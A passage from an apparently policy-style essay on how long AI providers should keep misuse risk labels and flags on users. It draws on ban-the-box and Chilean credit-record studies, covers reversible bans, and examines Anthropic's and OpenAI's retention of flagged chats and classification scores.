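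### When hiding a record shifts suspicion to other people

People who can't see someone's record may rely on cruder signals when making decisions. Several US states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on a job application. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward. Some employers had apparently begun to treat race as a sign of a criminal record.

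Doleac and Hansen estimated that these laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is less certain because when Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the dates of the laws, they found a similar effect in one national survey but no clear effect in a larger one.

Deleting records of past defaults can also hurt people with clean records. In 2012 Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. Andres Liberman and his colleagues found that total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer to lenders and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Many in the second group were poorer people with clean records, whom lenders could no longer tell apart from defaulters.

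An AI provider that erased every label might similarly become stricter with everyone who asks about security, or with users in certain countries. The danger seems smaller for AI accounts than for job applicants, because the provider can still see what each person is asking the model to do. It can also forbid its reviewers to use nationality in place of the erased labels. A machine-learning classifier could still learn such a substitute on its own, so the provider would need to compare false positives between groups before and after introducing an expiry rule.

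In both examples, the hidden records were often recent. A rule that removes only labels with little remaining predictive value should have a much smaller effect, since reviewers lose little by not seeing them.

### Matching the period to the evidence

Blumstein and Nakamura's results support keeping labels longer for some kinds of conduct than for others, since the risk after a robbery at 18 took about twice as long to fade as the risk after a burglary. A provider might also keep a label for a long time because one more attempt would be disastrous, even if a repeat is unlikely.

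How long a label lasts should also depend on how certain the provider is. A few automated flags for phishing emails are weak evidence against the tester, and if they are the only evidence, a fixed period of about a week seems long enough for extra checks. A much longer label is reasonable if a reviewer has read the conversations and found a real extortion attempt.

A risk label confirmed by a person should last longer only if that person had enough information to reject the computer's label. Michigan's agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators had also worked on. A reviewer who never saw the hospital's contract might confidently but wrongly confirm the tester's label.

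Under OpenAI's permanent block, people blocked by mistake lose access forever, even if OpenAI discovers the mistake. If OpenAI blocked 10,000 identifiers and was right 99% of the time, 100 people would be wrongly blocked. A provider could keep nearly all of the protection by making blocks indefinite but reversible and reviewing them once a year.

Rolling expiry doesn't work for bans, because a banned user can't build up a clean record on an account they can't use, so the provider has to choose a fixed term or a review. In October 2025, YouTube began letting some creators apply for a new channel a year after it closed their old one. An AI provider could do the same, then restore access in stages, starting with extra checks and no help with dual-use work.

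### What providers keep after a label ends

Expiry, like a successful appeal, achieves little if the old flags still count toward the next misuse risk score.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limits for business customers. Anthropic normally deletes other API requests and responses within 30 days. An older version of its policy applied the seven-year period to scores in all its products, without limiting it to flagged chats.

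Anthropic doesn't explain in these policies why it chose seven years, or whether a six-year-old score can still count against a user. If it flagged the tester's phishing email in March 2026, it could delete the email in March 2028 and keep the score until March 2033. For the last five years, a reviewer would have no text to check the score against, and the tester would have none to cite in an appeal. Deleting the text before the score protects privacy, since a score reveals much less than a conversation. But a score that nobody can check is a poor reason to restrict someone, so Anthropic should stop using it for enforcement once the text is gone.

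Deleting everything immediately would cause other problems. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers that had arranged for it to keep nothing (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Providers also need old conversations to hear appeals and measure their error rates. A company that changes its criteria for contacting the police, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, can't reconsider old cases if it has deleted the records.

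When the tester's label expires, the provider could remove the old flags from live scoring and from ordinary reviewers' view, but keep the conversations for a limited time for appeals, audits and investigations of serious harm. If it had recorded the phishing drill as a confirmed attack in its training data, it would have to correct that record too.
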